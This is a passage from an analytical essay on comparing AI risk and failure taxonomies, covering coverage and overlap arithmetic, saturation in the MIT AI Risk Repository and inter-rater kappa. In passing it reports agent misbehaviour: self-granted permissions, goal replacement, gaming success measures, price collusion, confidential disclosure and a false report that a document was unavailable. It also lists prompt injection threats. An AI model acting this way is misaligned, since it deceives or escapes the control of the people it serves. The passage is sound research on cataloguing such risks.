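A single broad label can fill several columns. SafetyBench, a set of test questions for language models, matches six of the seven categories with only two labels, "Illegal Activities" for five and "Offensiveness" for the sixth. Vidgen and colleagues noticed this and warned that broad categories make test results hard to interpret. They also acknowledged that some matches were imperfect but considered them reasonable.

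The effect is largest for indiscriminate weapons. At least ten taxonomies have a counterpart, but only two use a label that names chemical or biological weapons. The others use labels such as "Violence" and "Graphic Violence". The matching was also uneven, since "Violence" counts as a counterpart in OpenAI's filter but not in Microsoft's, though the filters' definitions may justify the difference. A filter trained to spot violent language could easily miss calm, technical instructions for making nerve gas, so the ten matches don't show that ten sets of compilers had separately thought about such weapons.

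Vidgen and colleagues concluded only that their taxonomy "contains similar categories to others that have been released", and they wrote elsewhere that it does not cover all possible hazards. They made a new taxonomy partly because the existing ones had gaps. In their table, all but one of the 17 taxonomies had something their own seven categories lacked, such as profanity, misinformation or sexual content. The team promised to review these additions for the next version.

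### What changed in AILuminate 1.0

The next version was named AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazard categories, all with test prompts. Seven are from the earlier comparison. The other five are privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice, which were already in the 13-category taxonomy but had no tests. The thirteenth category, elections, became part of specialised advice.

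The team also sorted the categories into three groups. Physical hazards, such as violent crimes and self-harm, can lead to bodily injury. Nonphysical hazards include fraud, hate and privacy breaches. Contextual hazards are harmless in some products and unacceptable in others, so a company can switch off the test for sexual content if its product is meant to produce such content.

The taxonomy's definitions changed more than its headings between versions 0.5 and 1.0. The headings barely changed, and someone who already believed that the field had settled on the right categories could take that as support. But version 0.5 divided non-violent crimes into six subcategories (theft, modern slavery, non-sexual child abuse, property damage, financial crime, and trade in illegal or regulated goods), none of which mentions computer crime. Version 1.0 lists "cybercrimes (e.g., hacking)" under the same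 heading.

The comparison table did not show this omission. It paired non-violent crimes with the HarmBench benchmark's category "Cybercrime & Unauthorized Intrusion", so the two lists appeared to agree. Vidgen and colleagues had said that their definitions were not exhaustive, so they may have meant to include hacking. But none of the six subcategories would have prompted an engineer to consider it.

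The elections category changed in the other direction. In version 0.5, it covered false information about when, where and how to vote. In version 1.0, raters check whether a chatbot's electoral advice comes with a disclaimer, not whether it is true. An answer that gave the wrong election date but told the user to confirm it with an official source would have fallen under the old category but would pass under the new one. A mapper who compared only the headings would miss this change, because elections appear in both versions.

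Some subjects are still missing because MLCommons decided not to cover them. Peter Mattson, one of the benchmark's leaders, told AIwire (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024) that AILuminate covers "product safety", meaning near-term hazards that come from users or affect them. This excludes economic and environmental harm, and systems that become too autonomous. Version 1.0 also has no general category for misinformation, although four of the 17 taxonomies in the earlier table had one.

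MLCommons did not regard its list as finished, even though its categories matched so many others. Ghosh and colleagues call the benchmark "comprehensive", but they also expect to add categories and discuss bias as a possible next one. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the organisation has since begun work on a separate reliability standard for AI agents.

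### The saturation argument

The MLCommons table compares lists at one moment. With a collection that grows over time, researchers can also track how often new material requires a new category. Researchers who conduct interviews often stop when further interviews bring up no new themes, a point they call saturation. Similarly, if new failure lists stop adding new categories, perhaps the existing categories are close to complete.

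The MIT AI Risk Repository provides the best record for testing this view. In its first release, Slattery and colleagues sorted 777 risks from 43 documents into 23 subdomains. The later figures come from the repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) and *Repository Update* (2025), and from the 2026 paper by Slattery and colleagues.

| Version | Documents | Risks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
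| December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | over 1,600 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The number of documents rose by 72% and the number of risks by 122%, while the number of subdomains rose by 4%. The balance between subjects was also fairly stable, with discrimination, privacy, unreliable systems, and cyberattacks and weapons being the four subdomains that the most documents covered in both 2024 and 2026. Part of that stability is automatic, because the original 43 documents still make up more than half of the collection. Still, if the categories had suited only the first batch, the 948 further entries should have required more changes to them.

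The added documents caused so little change partly because the subdomains are very broad. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" includes blackmail, plagiarism, impersonation and the creation of humiliating sexual images. A list of a hundred new scams would add a hundred risks to the repository without requiring another subdomain. Of the nine documents added in December 2025, one covered robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, and another covered AI agents that carry out scientific experiments, but neither subject led to a new subdomain.

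The growth in risks is also hard to interpret. Some of the 948 added entries restate old ideas, and others describe failures that no earlier document contained, but the published totals do not show how many are new. The case for saturation would be strong if nearly all were repeats. If many were new, compilers would still be finding specific failures at a good rate, even though the number of subdomains has stayed steady. Finding out would require comparing each new entry with all the earlier ones.

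The way the team maintained the repository also kept the number of subdomains down. From the second version onwards, a single researcher sorted the risks from each new document and took unclear cases to the rest of the team. In December 2024 the team described a major update, which might add or remove categories, as a "stretch goal" for the following year. An interviewer who claims saturation is supposed to have looked for new themes in every interview, whereas the team's routine was to fit each new risk into an existing category.

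### A category missing from dozens of documents

The saturation argument would have led to the wrong conclusion about multi-agent risks, which the repository's first edition lacked. The December 2024 update added 13 documents and about 300 risks but no subdomains, so a reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that the broad categories were complete. By the time the collection reached 65 documents, the team had added a subdomain for multi-agent risks.

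This was a substantial subject to miss. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* introduces a taxonomy of multi-agent risks and describes three main kinds of failure. In miscoordination, systems fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when they should not, such as in a market where they should compete.

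Collusion is especially easy to miss when examining one system at a time. If two shops each use an AI agent to set prices, both agents might learn that prices stay high when neither undercuts the other. Each agent would be doing what its owner wanted, and someone testing either one alone might find nothing wrong. The foundation notes that most earlier research and policy discussion concerned single agents or less advanced technology. Compilers who shared that focus could agree on many other categories and still all miss collusion.

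One new category from 31 further documents is not many, which gives the saturation argument some support, but the number partly depends on how the team drew its categories. The new category, multi-agent risks, includes errors that spread from one system to another and new security weaknesses. The team could have put the errors under unreliable systems and the weaknesses under attacks on AI systems. The repository would then still have 23 subdomains, and saturation would look perfect, although the documents would contain the same risks.

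More recently, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced version 2 of the company's AI security taxonomy, which adds a heading for "Agentic Autonomy Failures" with 11 entries. The heading covers agents that, for instance, give themselves wider permissions, replace their goals or game the measure of their success. The gap in Cisco's earlier version is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than the multi-agent case, because Microsoft's 2019 list already included reward hacking, which is much the same as gaming a measure of success.

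Slattery and colleagues do not claim their 24 subdomains are final. They expect new categories to emerge where the present ones meet, for example as developers combine language models with robots. They also see duplication in the agreement that other readers find reassuring. Over 75% of the documents discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the team hopes the repository will reduce such overlap and encourage future compilers to include newer subjects such as AI welfare.

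## The view that the figures reflect how the lists were built

A sceptic holds that the number of matches mostly reflects how the lists were built, whereas readers who stress gaps and readers who stress agreement both treat it as a fact about machine-learning failures. A list of countries and a list of cities have no entries in common, even if every city lies in one of the countries, but this doesn't show that either compiler lacked knowledge of geography. Similarly, an overlap of 20% or 70% between two failure lists may depend less on which failures the compilers knew about than on how finely they divided their subject and what they sorted it by.

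Two compilers who knew exactly the same failures could write lists with no entries in common, and a careful mapper could get a high or a low overlap figure from the same pair of lists. The sceptic therefore does not need to claim that anyone was careless.

### The same two lists at different levels of detail

In a hypothetical comparison, list A has five broad entries: security attacks, privacy breaches, false information, unfair treatment and environmental damage. List B has 20 narrow entries. Sixteen of them fall under A's first four entries, four under each. For example, prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft and evasion attacks all fall under security attacks. B's other four entries cover the effects of heavy AI use on people: lost skills, emotional dependence, isolation and unquestioning trust.

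| How the analyst compares the lists | Coverage of A by B | Coverage of B by A | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 0/5 = 0% | 0/20 = 0% | 0/25 = 0% |
| Broader and narrower matches also count | 4/5 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% | No single value |
| B's entries grouped into five broad categories | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% | 4/6 = 67% |

The lists have no exact matches because none of the narrow entries means the same as a broad one. When broader and narrower matches also count, coverage rises to 80% in both directions. In the last row, the analyst groups B's entries into categories as broad as A's. Four of these match categories in A, and the four leftover entries form a fifth, "effects on users". The two lists then share four of six distinct categories.

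The analyst's choices in grouping entries can change the overlap figure, even when those entries match nothing in the other list. If the analyst thinks the four leftover entries are too different to share a category, B has eight broad categories instead of five, and overlap falls to 4/9, or 44%.

Another option is to divide A's entries until they are as narrow as B's, but the result depends on what A's compilers had in mind. Suppose they would have listed eight narrow entries under each of the four shared categories, including all of B's, and four more under environmental damage. A would then have 36 entries and B 20, with 16 in common, so the overlap would be 16 of 40 distinct entries, or 40%. A comparison at the broad level would miss 16 failures that A's compilers knew about and B lacks, because each falls under a shared category.

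An analyst comparing published lists has to make decisions such as which level of a list to use. AIR 2024, for example, has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 entries, and the analyst could use any of them.

### A list of 38 threats and two lists of ten

A recent security taxonomy, *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), closely resembles the invented example. It lists 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. It maps the threats to two of OWASP's top-ten lists, one for applications built on language models and one for AI agents.

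Every entry on both OWASP lists has at least one counterpart among the 38 threats. All 38 threats also fall under entries on the language-model list, so coverage between those two lists is 100% in both directions. But if each entry could match only one threat, and each threat only one entry, their overlap could not exceed 10/38, or 26%. For example, Shen and colleagues put five threats under OWASP's single entry for prompt injection. They separate direct from indirect injection because the two need different detection methods.

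Some of the matches behind the 100% are loose. One of the two counterparts to OWASP's "Misinformation" is "Planning / Agent Logic Drift", in which an attacker gradually steers an agent away from its original goals. A reader looking for entries about false statements by a chatbot would not expect to find this one.

Shen and colleagues also say that three threats have no OWASP counterpart, including the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after passing an initial check. But their table places all three under OWASP's entry for supply-chain weaknesses. Both the claim and the table are defensible, since OWASP has no specific entry for rug pulls but its supply-chain entry is wide enough to include them. Coverage of the 38 threats is 100% if these three count as covered and 92% (35/38) if they don't. It would be much lower if the analyst required a specific counterpart for every threat.

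### Content filters with different categories

The same difficulty arises when researchers test several products on one set of examples. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, which measures how well content filters recognise harmful text in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its taxonomy has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, self-harm, physical violence and other misconduct. Four of these have two levels of severity, so the taxonomy has ten entries if each level is counted separately.

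The team compared 13 filters. Two needed no real mapping, because WildGuard only classifies prompts as harmful or not and gpt-oss-safeguard uses RabakBench's definitions as its policy. For the other 11, the team matched each filter's categories to RabakBench's by comparing definitions.

Many of these matches are not one-to-one. OpenAI's "Hate/threatening" corresponds to both severe hate and violence, and Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts" corresponds to parts of three categories. Conversely, four of the six labels in Perspective API, a filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, correspond to insults. The table shows the coverage of four of the filters under the team's mapping.

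| Filter | Filter's categories with a counterpart | RabakBench's 6 categories covered | RabakBench's 10 finer entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 6/6 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 4/4 = 100% | 4/6 = 67% | 6/10 = 60% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13/13 = 100% | 6/6 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 9/13 = 69% | 6/6 = 100% | 8/10 = 80% |

LlamaGuard 3 has 13 categories with much the same names as those of MLCommons, and they cover 100% of RabakBench at the upper level. At the finer level, it lacks counterparts for mild sexual content and for conduct that is legal but socially unacceptable. The 100% at the upper level depends on a loose match between "Defamation" and insults. RabakBench's examples of insults include mocking someone's singing, which is rude but need not involve a false claim about them.

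A finer comparison can also suggest a gap that may not exist. According to the mapping, Qwen3Guard has a counterpart for discriminatory remarks but none for a worse form of hate, explicit calls to harm an ethnic or religious group. The filter's "Violent" category probably catches many such calls, but the mapping links that category only to violence and illegal misconduct.

Chua and colleagues acknowledge that some imprecision is unavoidable when categories differ in definition and scope, so they based their main results on whether a filter flagged a text under any of the mapped categories. This is a sensible way to compare filters because it depends much less on how well the categories match. But it discards most of the information about which harms each filter misses, which a comparison of failure lists is supposed to provide.

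### Merging nine datasets into 15 categories

Mo, Wen and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) when they combined 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets. They first merged overlapping categories, such as "violence and physical harm" from one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" from another, leaving 19. They then merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, leaving 15.

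The second round of merging shows how a practical decision can affect coverage. Before the merge, a dataset that included hate speech but not discrimination would have matched one of two categories. Afterwards, it would match the single combined category, and its omission of discrimination would no longer appear as a gap.

After aligning the categories, the team relabelled every conversation instead of translating the old labels into the new ones, because direct mapping "introduces mismatch and noise". Some of the datasets recorded only whether a conversation was safe, so they had no category labels to translate. Three language models from different companies labelled each conversation, and the team accepted a result only if all three agreed on both the safety verdict and the categories. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations. Human annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38%.

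The 38% measures disagreement among three models, not mistakes in translated labels, so it is not an error rate for direct mapping. The sceptic has better support in the finding that 35% of the unsafe conversations belonged in more than one category. If two dataset builders each allow only one label per conversation, they can file such a conversation differently even when they agree entirely about what is wrong with it.

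### One leak under four headings

Lists with the same level of detail can still fail to match if their compilers sorted failures by different principles. Suppose a company trains a support chatbot on customers' emails without removing personal details. After release, someone discovers a series of prompts that makes the chatbot repeat a customer's home address. Four competent compilers might record this event in four ways:

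| Organising principle | Likely entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Personal details left in training data |
| Consequence | Loss of privacy |
| Lifecycle stage | Errors in data preparation |
| Attack method | Extraction of training data |

No two of these entries mean the same thing. A strict mapper would find no exact or close matches and would at most record some pairs as "related", which many analysts would not count. Coverage would then be 0% in every direction, even though an engineer using any one of the lists would have some reason to check for leaks.

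Even a single sorting principle may allow more than one placement. The company made its mistake before training the model, but the leak happened after release, so a compiler who sorts by lifecycle stage could justify listing the failure under either stage.

Many published lists combine several principles. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a large catalogue for people who write technical standards for general-purpose AI. Its headings include lifecycle stages, such as model development and deployment, as well as attacks and impacts. The leaked address could reasonably go under training data, attacks or effects on privacy. The team acknowledge that their headings overlap and say they meant them as a search aid, not a taxonomy.

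### Causes and effects in the MIT repository

In an appendix, Gipiškis and colleagues criticise the MIT AI Risk Repository for mixing causes with effects. The repository has a causal taxonomy, which records whether a person or an AI system caused a risk, whether they did so intentionally, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. It also has a domain taxonomy, which contains the 24 subdomains. The critics point out that the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations describes causes, even though the repository has the causal taxonomy for those.

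The criticism is fair. "Compromise of privacy" is a harm to people, whereas "lack of capability or robustness" is a property of a system that can lead to many different harms. Mixing the two also affects the repository's coverage figures, because each entry counts towards only one subdomain. For example, a warning that an unreliable medical chatbot might give patients false information names both a cause and its effect, but the repository counts it under one and leaves the other blank.

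The median document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Some of the blanks probably arose this way, though the published totals do not show how many. This explanation works less well for the rarest subjects, such as AI welfare, which a mapper would be unlikely to file under privacy or robustness.

Gipiškis and colleagues propose keeping harms in one taxonomy and describing their sources along separate dimensions, such as who acted, whether they meant to, and when the risk emerged. They found this separation hard to maintain. Their own taxonomy of harms includes "automated decision-making" and "political usage", which are activities that may not harm anyone. They also observe that a false statement by a model could count as a capability, because the model can write fiction, or as an inadequacy, because it failed to produce a true one.

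They conclude that there is "no obvious best way" to arrange a long list, and that completeness matters more than organisation. The sceptic can gladly accept the first claim. The second is harder to act on, because checking whether a list is complete usually means comparing it with other lists, and how they are organised matters a great deal for that comparison.

### Separate axes for source, failure and harm

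*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, develops the idea of separate dimensions for AI agents. The project built a filter that examines everything an agent does during a task, including its use of tools. The paper starts from the objection that flat lists place prompt injection next to unauthorised access as if they were the same kind of failure. Unauthorised access may result from prompt injection, which is a way for a risk to enter a system.

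The taxonomy therefore gives each unsafe run three labels. If the leaky support chatbot were an agent and the person who prompted it had bad intentions, the labels might be these:

| Axis | Question it answers | Number of labels | Label for the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where did the risk come from? | 8 | Malicious user instruction |
| Failure mode | What did the agent do wrong? | 14 | Unauthorised information disclosure |
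| Real-world harm | What damage followed? | 10 | Privacy and confidentiality harm |

The 14 failure modes include four kinds of tool misuse. Putting attacks and harms on separate axes makes mapping easier, because a mapper can compare a list of attacks with the first axis and a list of harms with the third. A leak can then go under more than one heading. The 32 labels can also describe up to 1,120 combinations, far more than the number of entries in most flat lists. An analyst who wants an overlap figure therefore still has to choose a level of detail, by counting either labels or combinations.

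The axes also overlap more than the table suggests. *AgentDoG* treats unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction but as a form of agent behaviour in a later section. "Flawed reasoning" is part of the description of one risk source, "Inherent Agent or LLM Failures", and also appears among the failure modes as "Flawed Planning or Reasoning". A mapper who found "poor reasoning" on another list could match it to either.

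In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently people can apply these axes. Three graduate students with experience in agent safety each labelled the same 50 unsafe runs. Their choices matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for risk source and for harm, but only 67.3% of the time for failure mode. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to failure modes with very similar meanings. Even when separate axes remove the need to choose between a cause and its effect, the mapper still has to choose between similar entries on the same axis.

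### MAST and agents that serve different owners

Entries in two lists may also look alike but describe different problems, because the compilers studied different kinds of system. One example involves MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Mert Cemri and colleagues of 14 failure modes in systems of several language-model agents. They studied agents that share a workspace and a coordinator, and the failure modes they list include repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early.

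In October 2026, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, looked at agents that work for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. Each agent had private documents and tools that the others could not see. From more than 2,500 recorded runs, the team derived 20 failure modes. They then matched each one to its nearest counterpart in MAST and labelled the correspondence:

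| Label | Meaning | Failure modes | Example | Nearest MAST mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | The failure occurs in both settings | 5 | An agent submits its work before others have replied | Premature termination |
| Sharper | MAST has a similar failure, but separate owners make it more acute | 6 | An agent never contacts another that holds material it needs | Fail to ask for clarification |
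| Reframed | The MAST failure changes its meaning | 2 | An agent reveals its owner's private information | Information withholding |
| Native | MAST has no counterpart | 7 | Agents collude to defeat the rules of a market | None |

MAST covers 5 (25%), 11 (55%) or 13 (65%) of the 20 failure modes, depending on which labels count as a match. A plain yes-or-no mapping would probably give the highest figure, since 13 entries have something in the MAST column.

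The two reframed entries show what such a mapping would hide. In MAST, an agent fails if it withholds information that its colleagues need. When agents serve different owners, an agent may be right to withhold information, and the failure is to reveal it. In one run, agents for a vendor and a client settled a dispute over poor service and both recorded the same credit of $24,000. The settlement passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent had disclosed a confidential explanation of what went wrong. If an engineer had read that MAST covered this failure and had tested for withheld information, the test would have missed the disclosure.

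The other reframed entry also reverses a MAST failure. MAST has an entry for agents that disobey their task specification, which Shekkizhar and colleagues match to agents that follow a private instruction despite evidence that they should not. In their example, one agent approved a software release, as its instructions required, although a security agent had blocked it. The usual match relations have no term for two entries that describe opposite acts. A mapper could choose "related", but that would group the pair with many loose associations.

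A "sharper" match loses less information, but it can still mislead someone looking for a remedy. For example, an agent that fails to ask for a file may come across it anyway in a shared workspace, but if the file belongs to another company, asking is usually the only way to get it.

The label "native" also needs some care. Shekkizhar and colleagues use it for failures that can arise only with separate owners, private information or isolated systems. Collusion between buyers fits that description well, but they also apply the label to an agent's mistaken belief that it lacks an ability. In one case, an agent whose browser tool was blocked reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. An agent working alone could make the same mistake, so its absence from MAST may have little to do with the kind of system MAST's compilers studied.

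The comparison is less complete in the other direction. Nine of MAST's 14 failure modes are listed as the nearest match for at least one of the new ones. The team explain that three others, including the loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own records. The comparison omits the remaining two, so a reader cannot tell whether the team looked for counterparts and found none. They call the whole mapping "many-to-one and approximate".

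### Counting cases instead of entries

When an entry in one list has no counterpart in another, users of the other list may still find the problem. In one of the runs, an agent preparing a legal memorandum contacted none of the three agents available to it, then reported that an important letter was unavailable, although one of the three had it. Shekkizhar and colleagues use this run to illustrate two failure modes, the agent's silence and its false report, and only the silence has a counterpart in MAST. A reviewer using MAST could still have found the problem by recording a failure to ask for clarification.

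In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give figures that show how counting entries differs from counting cases. Their taxonomy of why agents fail has nine categories, four of which have no MAST label: invalid tool calls, requests that no available tool can fulfil, blocks by safety or access rules, and system failures. MAST therefore covers at most five of the nine categories (56%). But when they ran an automatic diagnosis on 1,022 runs from MAST's own collection, only 7.6% of the runs received a category that MAST lacks.

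The 7.6% figure is rough because the automatic diagnosis chose the right category only 59% of the time on a hand-labelled set that came mostly from the same collection. The choice of cases also matters, since one would expect MAST's categories to suit MAST's own runs. Barke and colleagues labelled failed runs from other systems by hand. In those runs, the four categories account for about 8% of the main failures for an agent handling retail orders, 14% for agents diagnosing faults in cloud services, and 30% for Magentic-One, a system that browses the web and works with files. Most of the 30% comes from safety or access rules that stopped the agents from continuing.

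Counting cases helps show how often a gap matters in practice, but the result depends on which systems the researchers sampled as well as on the lists. Counting also gives little weight to rare failures, which is a drawback if they do the most damage.

### What a common level and axis can fix

The best reply to the sceptic is that most of these effects have remedies. Before counting, an analyst can choose one level of detail and one organising principle, then group or divide the entries on both lists to fit. Reporting the result at two or three levels of detail also shows readers how much it depends on the level chosen. Careful comparisons can therefore still be useful, even though careless ones produce arbitrary figures.

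Some differences also remain under any reasonable rearrangement of the entries. In the invented example, overlap ranged from 0% to 67%, but list B had no entry on environmental damage, and list A had none on the effects of heavy use on people. Those entries would match only under a category as wide as "harm from AI", which would make every entry match.

This suggests that the weight given to a comparison's results should depend on how broad the compared entries are. A missing narrow entry is weak evidence of a gap, because a broader entry may include it. A difference in detail cannot explain why a broad subject has no counterpart, broad or narrow, on the other list. Agreement is stronger evidence of similarity when the shared entry is narrow, such as indirect prompt injection, because two lists that both mention security may have little else in common.

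By this test, the MAST comparison contains some real differences. Shekkizhar and colleagues accepted loose and even reversed matches, yet found nothing in MAST resembling collusion. LlamaGuard 3's categories for privacy, intellectual property, specialised advice and elections also have no counterpart at either of RabakBench's levels. Chua and colleagues deliberately kept such subjects out of their comparison, but this is still a difference in content that regrouping would not remove.

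Comparing lists organised on different principles takes an extra step. Before recording that "loss of privacy" has no counterpart on a list of attacks, the mapper should look for attacks that could cause it, such as the extraction of training data. The gap is probably real if the list has no such attack, but if it has one, the two compilers may have described different parts of the same problem.

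These remedies weaken the sceptic's case against comparison in general, but not the case against reporting a single percentage without explaining the method behind it. The mapper must still decide whether lost skills and emotional dependence belong in one broad category, or whether an attack is close enough to its consequence to count as a match, and another mapper might decide differently.

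## Whether two mappers would produce the same mapping

Coverage and overlap figures combine many separate decisions about whether two entries mean the same thing. If a second careful mapper would have made those decisions differently, an apparent gap may be due more to the first mapper's judgment than to the lists.

Wording alone rarely settles whether two entries match. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data, or to people's freedom from government surveillance. A mapper who matches entries by title could record agreement between two compilers who were worried about different things.

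To find out how much the mapper matters, two people can map the same lists without consulting each other and then compare their decisions.

### What kappa measures

The percentage of decisions on which two mappers agree is misleading because most pairs of entries are plainly unrelated. Suppose two mappers each judge the 670 pairs between a list of 67 entries and a list of ten. If each marks 20 pairs as matches and only ten of those are the same, they agree on 97% of their decisions, even though each mapper marked only half of the other's matches.

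| | Mapper B: match | Mapper B: no match |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper A: match | 10 | 10 |
| Mapper A: no match | 10 | 640 |

They agree on 650 of the 670 pairs, or 97%, yet each rejects half of the matches that the other found.

Kappa corrects for this by asking how often the mappers would have agreed if each had handed out the same number of matches at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

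In the example, the probability that both mappers would mark a given pair as a match by chance is 20/670 × 20/670, and the probability that both would reject it is 650/670 × 650/670. The sum is 0.942. Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Kappa measures agreement on individual decisions rather than totals. Both mappers in the example count 20 matches, so they might well publish similar coverage figures. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), which examines labels for language models' reasoning errors, notes that two raters can apply a label about equally often while disagreeing about which items deserve it. A coverage figure can therefore be fairly stable across mappers even when the list of gaps behind it varies, and an engineer deciding which failures to add needs that list.

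### Two lists of hazards from one clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues compared two ways of finding hazards at a London service whose pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots (*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, 2014). One was HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. The other was the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator takes each step of the work and asks what would happen if it went wrong, for example "What if the patient list was not obtained".

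Two groups of five took part, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. They met on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. The SWIFT session produced 61 risks in two hours, while the HFMEA session took six hours and produced 72.

Two of the researchers then worked separately to decide which risks on each list had a match on the other. Their kappa was 0.48, the same as in the invented example, though they judged each risk once instead of every possible pair. They were better prepared than most mappers because they had attended both workshops, and both lists followed the same steps of the same clinic's work. Someone comparing a company's published list with a university's usually has only the text to work from.

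Both researchers reported difficulty with risks that matched only in part. For example, the HFMEA group had listed a failure to identify patients' special requirements, while the SWIFT group had listed only being unaware that a patient needed transport. If the only options were yes and no, one mapper could reasonably accept that pair and another reject it. The researchers added a "partial match" category and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

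| | SWIFT's 61 risks | HFMEA's 72 risks |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partially matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |
| Coverage if only full matches count | 28% | 22% |
| Coverage if partial matches also count | 46% | 42% |

Each method found less than half of what the other found, even when partial matches are counted. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether they are counted. This matters most for the 12 hazards that the HFMEA group rated most serious and marked for further analysis. SWIFT fully matched none of them and partially matched five, so its coverage was 0% without partial matches and 42% with them.

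The two lists have different numbers of full matches, 17 and 16, because some matches were not one-to-one. The SWIFT group listed "Patient is unaware of invite" as one risk, while the HFMEA group split it into two, depending on which invitation failed to arrive. If the HFMEA group had written a single entry, its total and its number of matches would each have been one lower, even though its members would have known just as much.

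Other decisions could have gone differently. The SWIFT group listed two risks about recording doses in a patient's notes, and the HFMEA group listed "Incorrect documentation", "Incomplete documentation" and "Failure to document". Potts and colleagues counted the first two HFMEA entries as full matches but the third as partial, because it was broader than the SWIFT risks. "Incorrect documentation" looks just as broad, so another pair of researchers might have called all three partial. Resolving disagreements by consensus doesn't show whether a different pair would have produced the same mapping.

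### Mapping 65 workflow failures to MAST

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares its list of AI agent failures with MAST, the taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, and directly checks its own mapping. The list has 65 types of failure, and the evidence for it includes 1,196 "episodes", each a single failure recorded on GitHub.

All 14 of MAST's failure modes matched at least one of the 65 types, but 63% of the GitHub episodes fell in types with no MAST counterpart. Much of this is because MAST concentrates on how agents work together, while the newer list also includes faults in the software around them.

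However, the 63% depends heavily on one decision. "External API/Tool Failure", where outside software the agent relies on breaks or changes, accounts for 315 episodes, 26% of the total. Li, Bahsoon and Chen include tool failures among the things their list can express better than MAST, so their mapping presumably gives this type no counterpart in MAST. A more generous mapper who matched it to a MAST entry would cut the 63% to 37%.

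The team also judged 50 randomly chosen episodes directly, asking whether MAST could express each failure. They decided that it could not express 39 of them, while the mapping between types implied that it could not express 33. The two approaches gave the same answer for only 36 of the 50 episodes, even though their totals were fairly close.

The calculation that follows uses those three totals and does not come from the paper. Together they fix every cell of the table:

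| | Type mapping: not expressible | Type mapping: expressible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement: not expressible | 29 | 10 | 39 |
| Direct judgement: expressible | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

Observed agreement is 36/50, or 0.72. Chance agreement is (0.78 × 0.66) + (0.22 × 0.34), or 0.59. Kappa is (0.72 − 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.59), or about 0.32. Because the sample is small, the rough 95% interval is wide, from about 0 to 0.6, but even a kappa of 0.6 would mean substantial disagreement between the mappers.

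The problem appears in the second column, where seventeen episodes belonged to types with a MAST counterpart, but MAST could not express ten of them when they were judged directly. Two categories can match in general even if many cases in one do not fit the other. For instance, a type for misused tools might match a MAST mode about ignoring instructions, but many agents misuse a tool only because they mistype a command.

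The categories seem usable. A second person sorted 150 of the GitHub episodes into the 65 types without seeing the first person's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.65. For MAST, *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.77 between the taxonomy's automatic annotator and experts. Sorting cases into either list therefore appears more reliable than using the link between the lists to predict whether a case will fit the other one.

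Written rules probably help mappers agree. In an early trial by Li, Bahsoon and Chen, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases fell on the border between categories. They then refined their definitions and added rules for those cases. For example, a failed request to a tool counts as the agent's fault if the agent supplied the wrong details, but not if the service was down. Mappers could agree on similar rules before they start, such as always recording a broader entry as a partial match.

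### Labelling text with the MIT repository's categories

A mapper can sort the entries of both lists into a third list, such as the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, instead of linking the two directly. The result then depends on how consistently people apply those subdomains. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply them reliably, and they call for a study with coders from outside their team.

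*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence so far. It used the subdomains to record which AI risks 200 large companies publicly acknowledge. A language model labelled passages from the companies' documents, and people independently coded a random sample of 500. The ranges below cover different pairings of coders.

| Question | Measure | Two people | The model and a person |
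|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any AI risk? | Kappa | 0.43–0.72 | 0.64–0.88 |
| Which of the 24 risks does it acknowledge? | Jaccard index | 0.48–0.64 | 0.51–0.76 |

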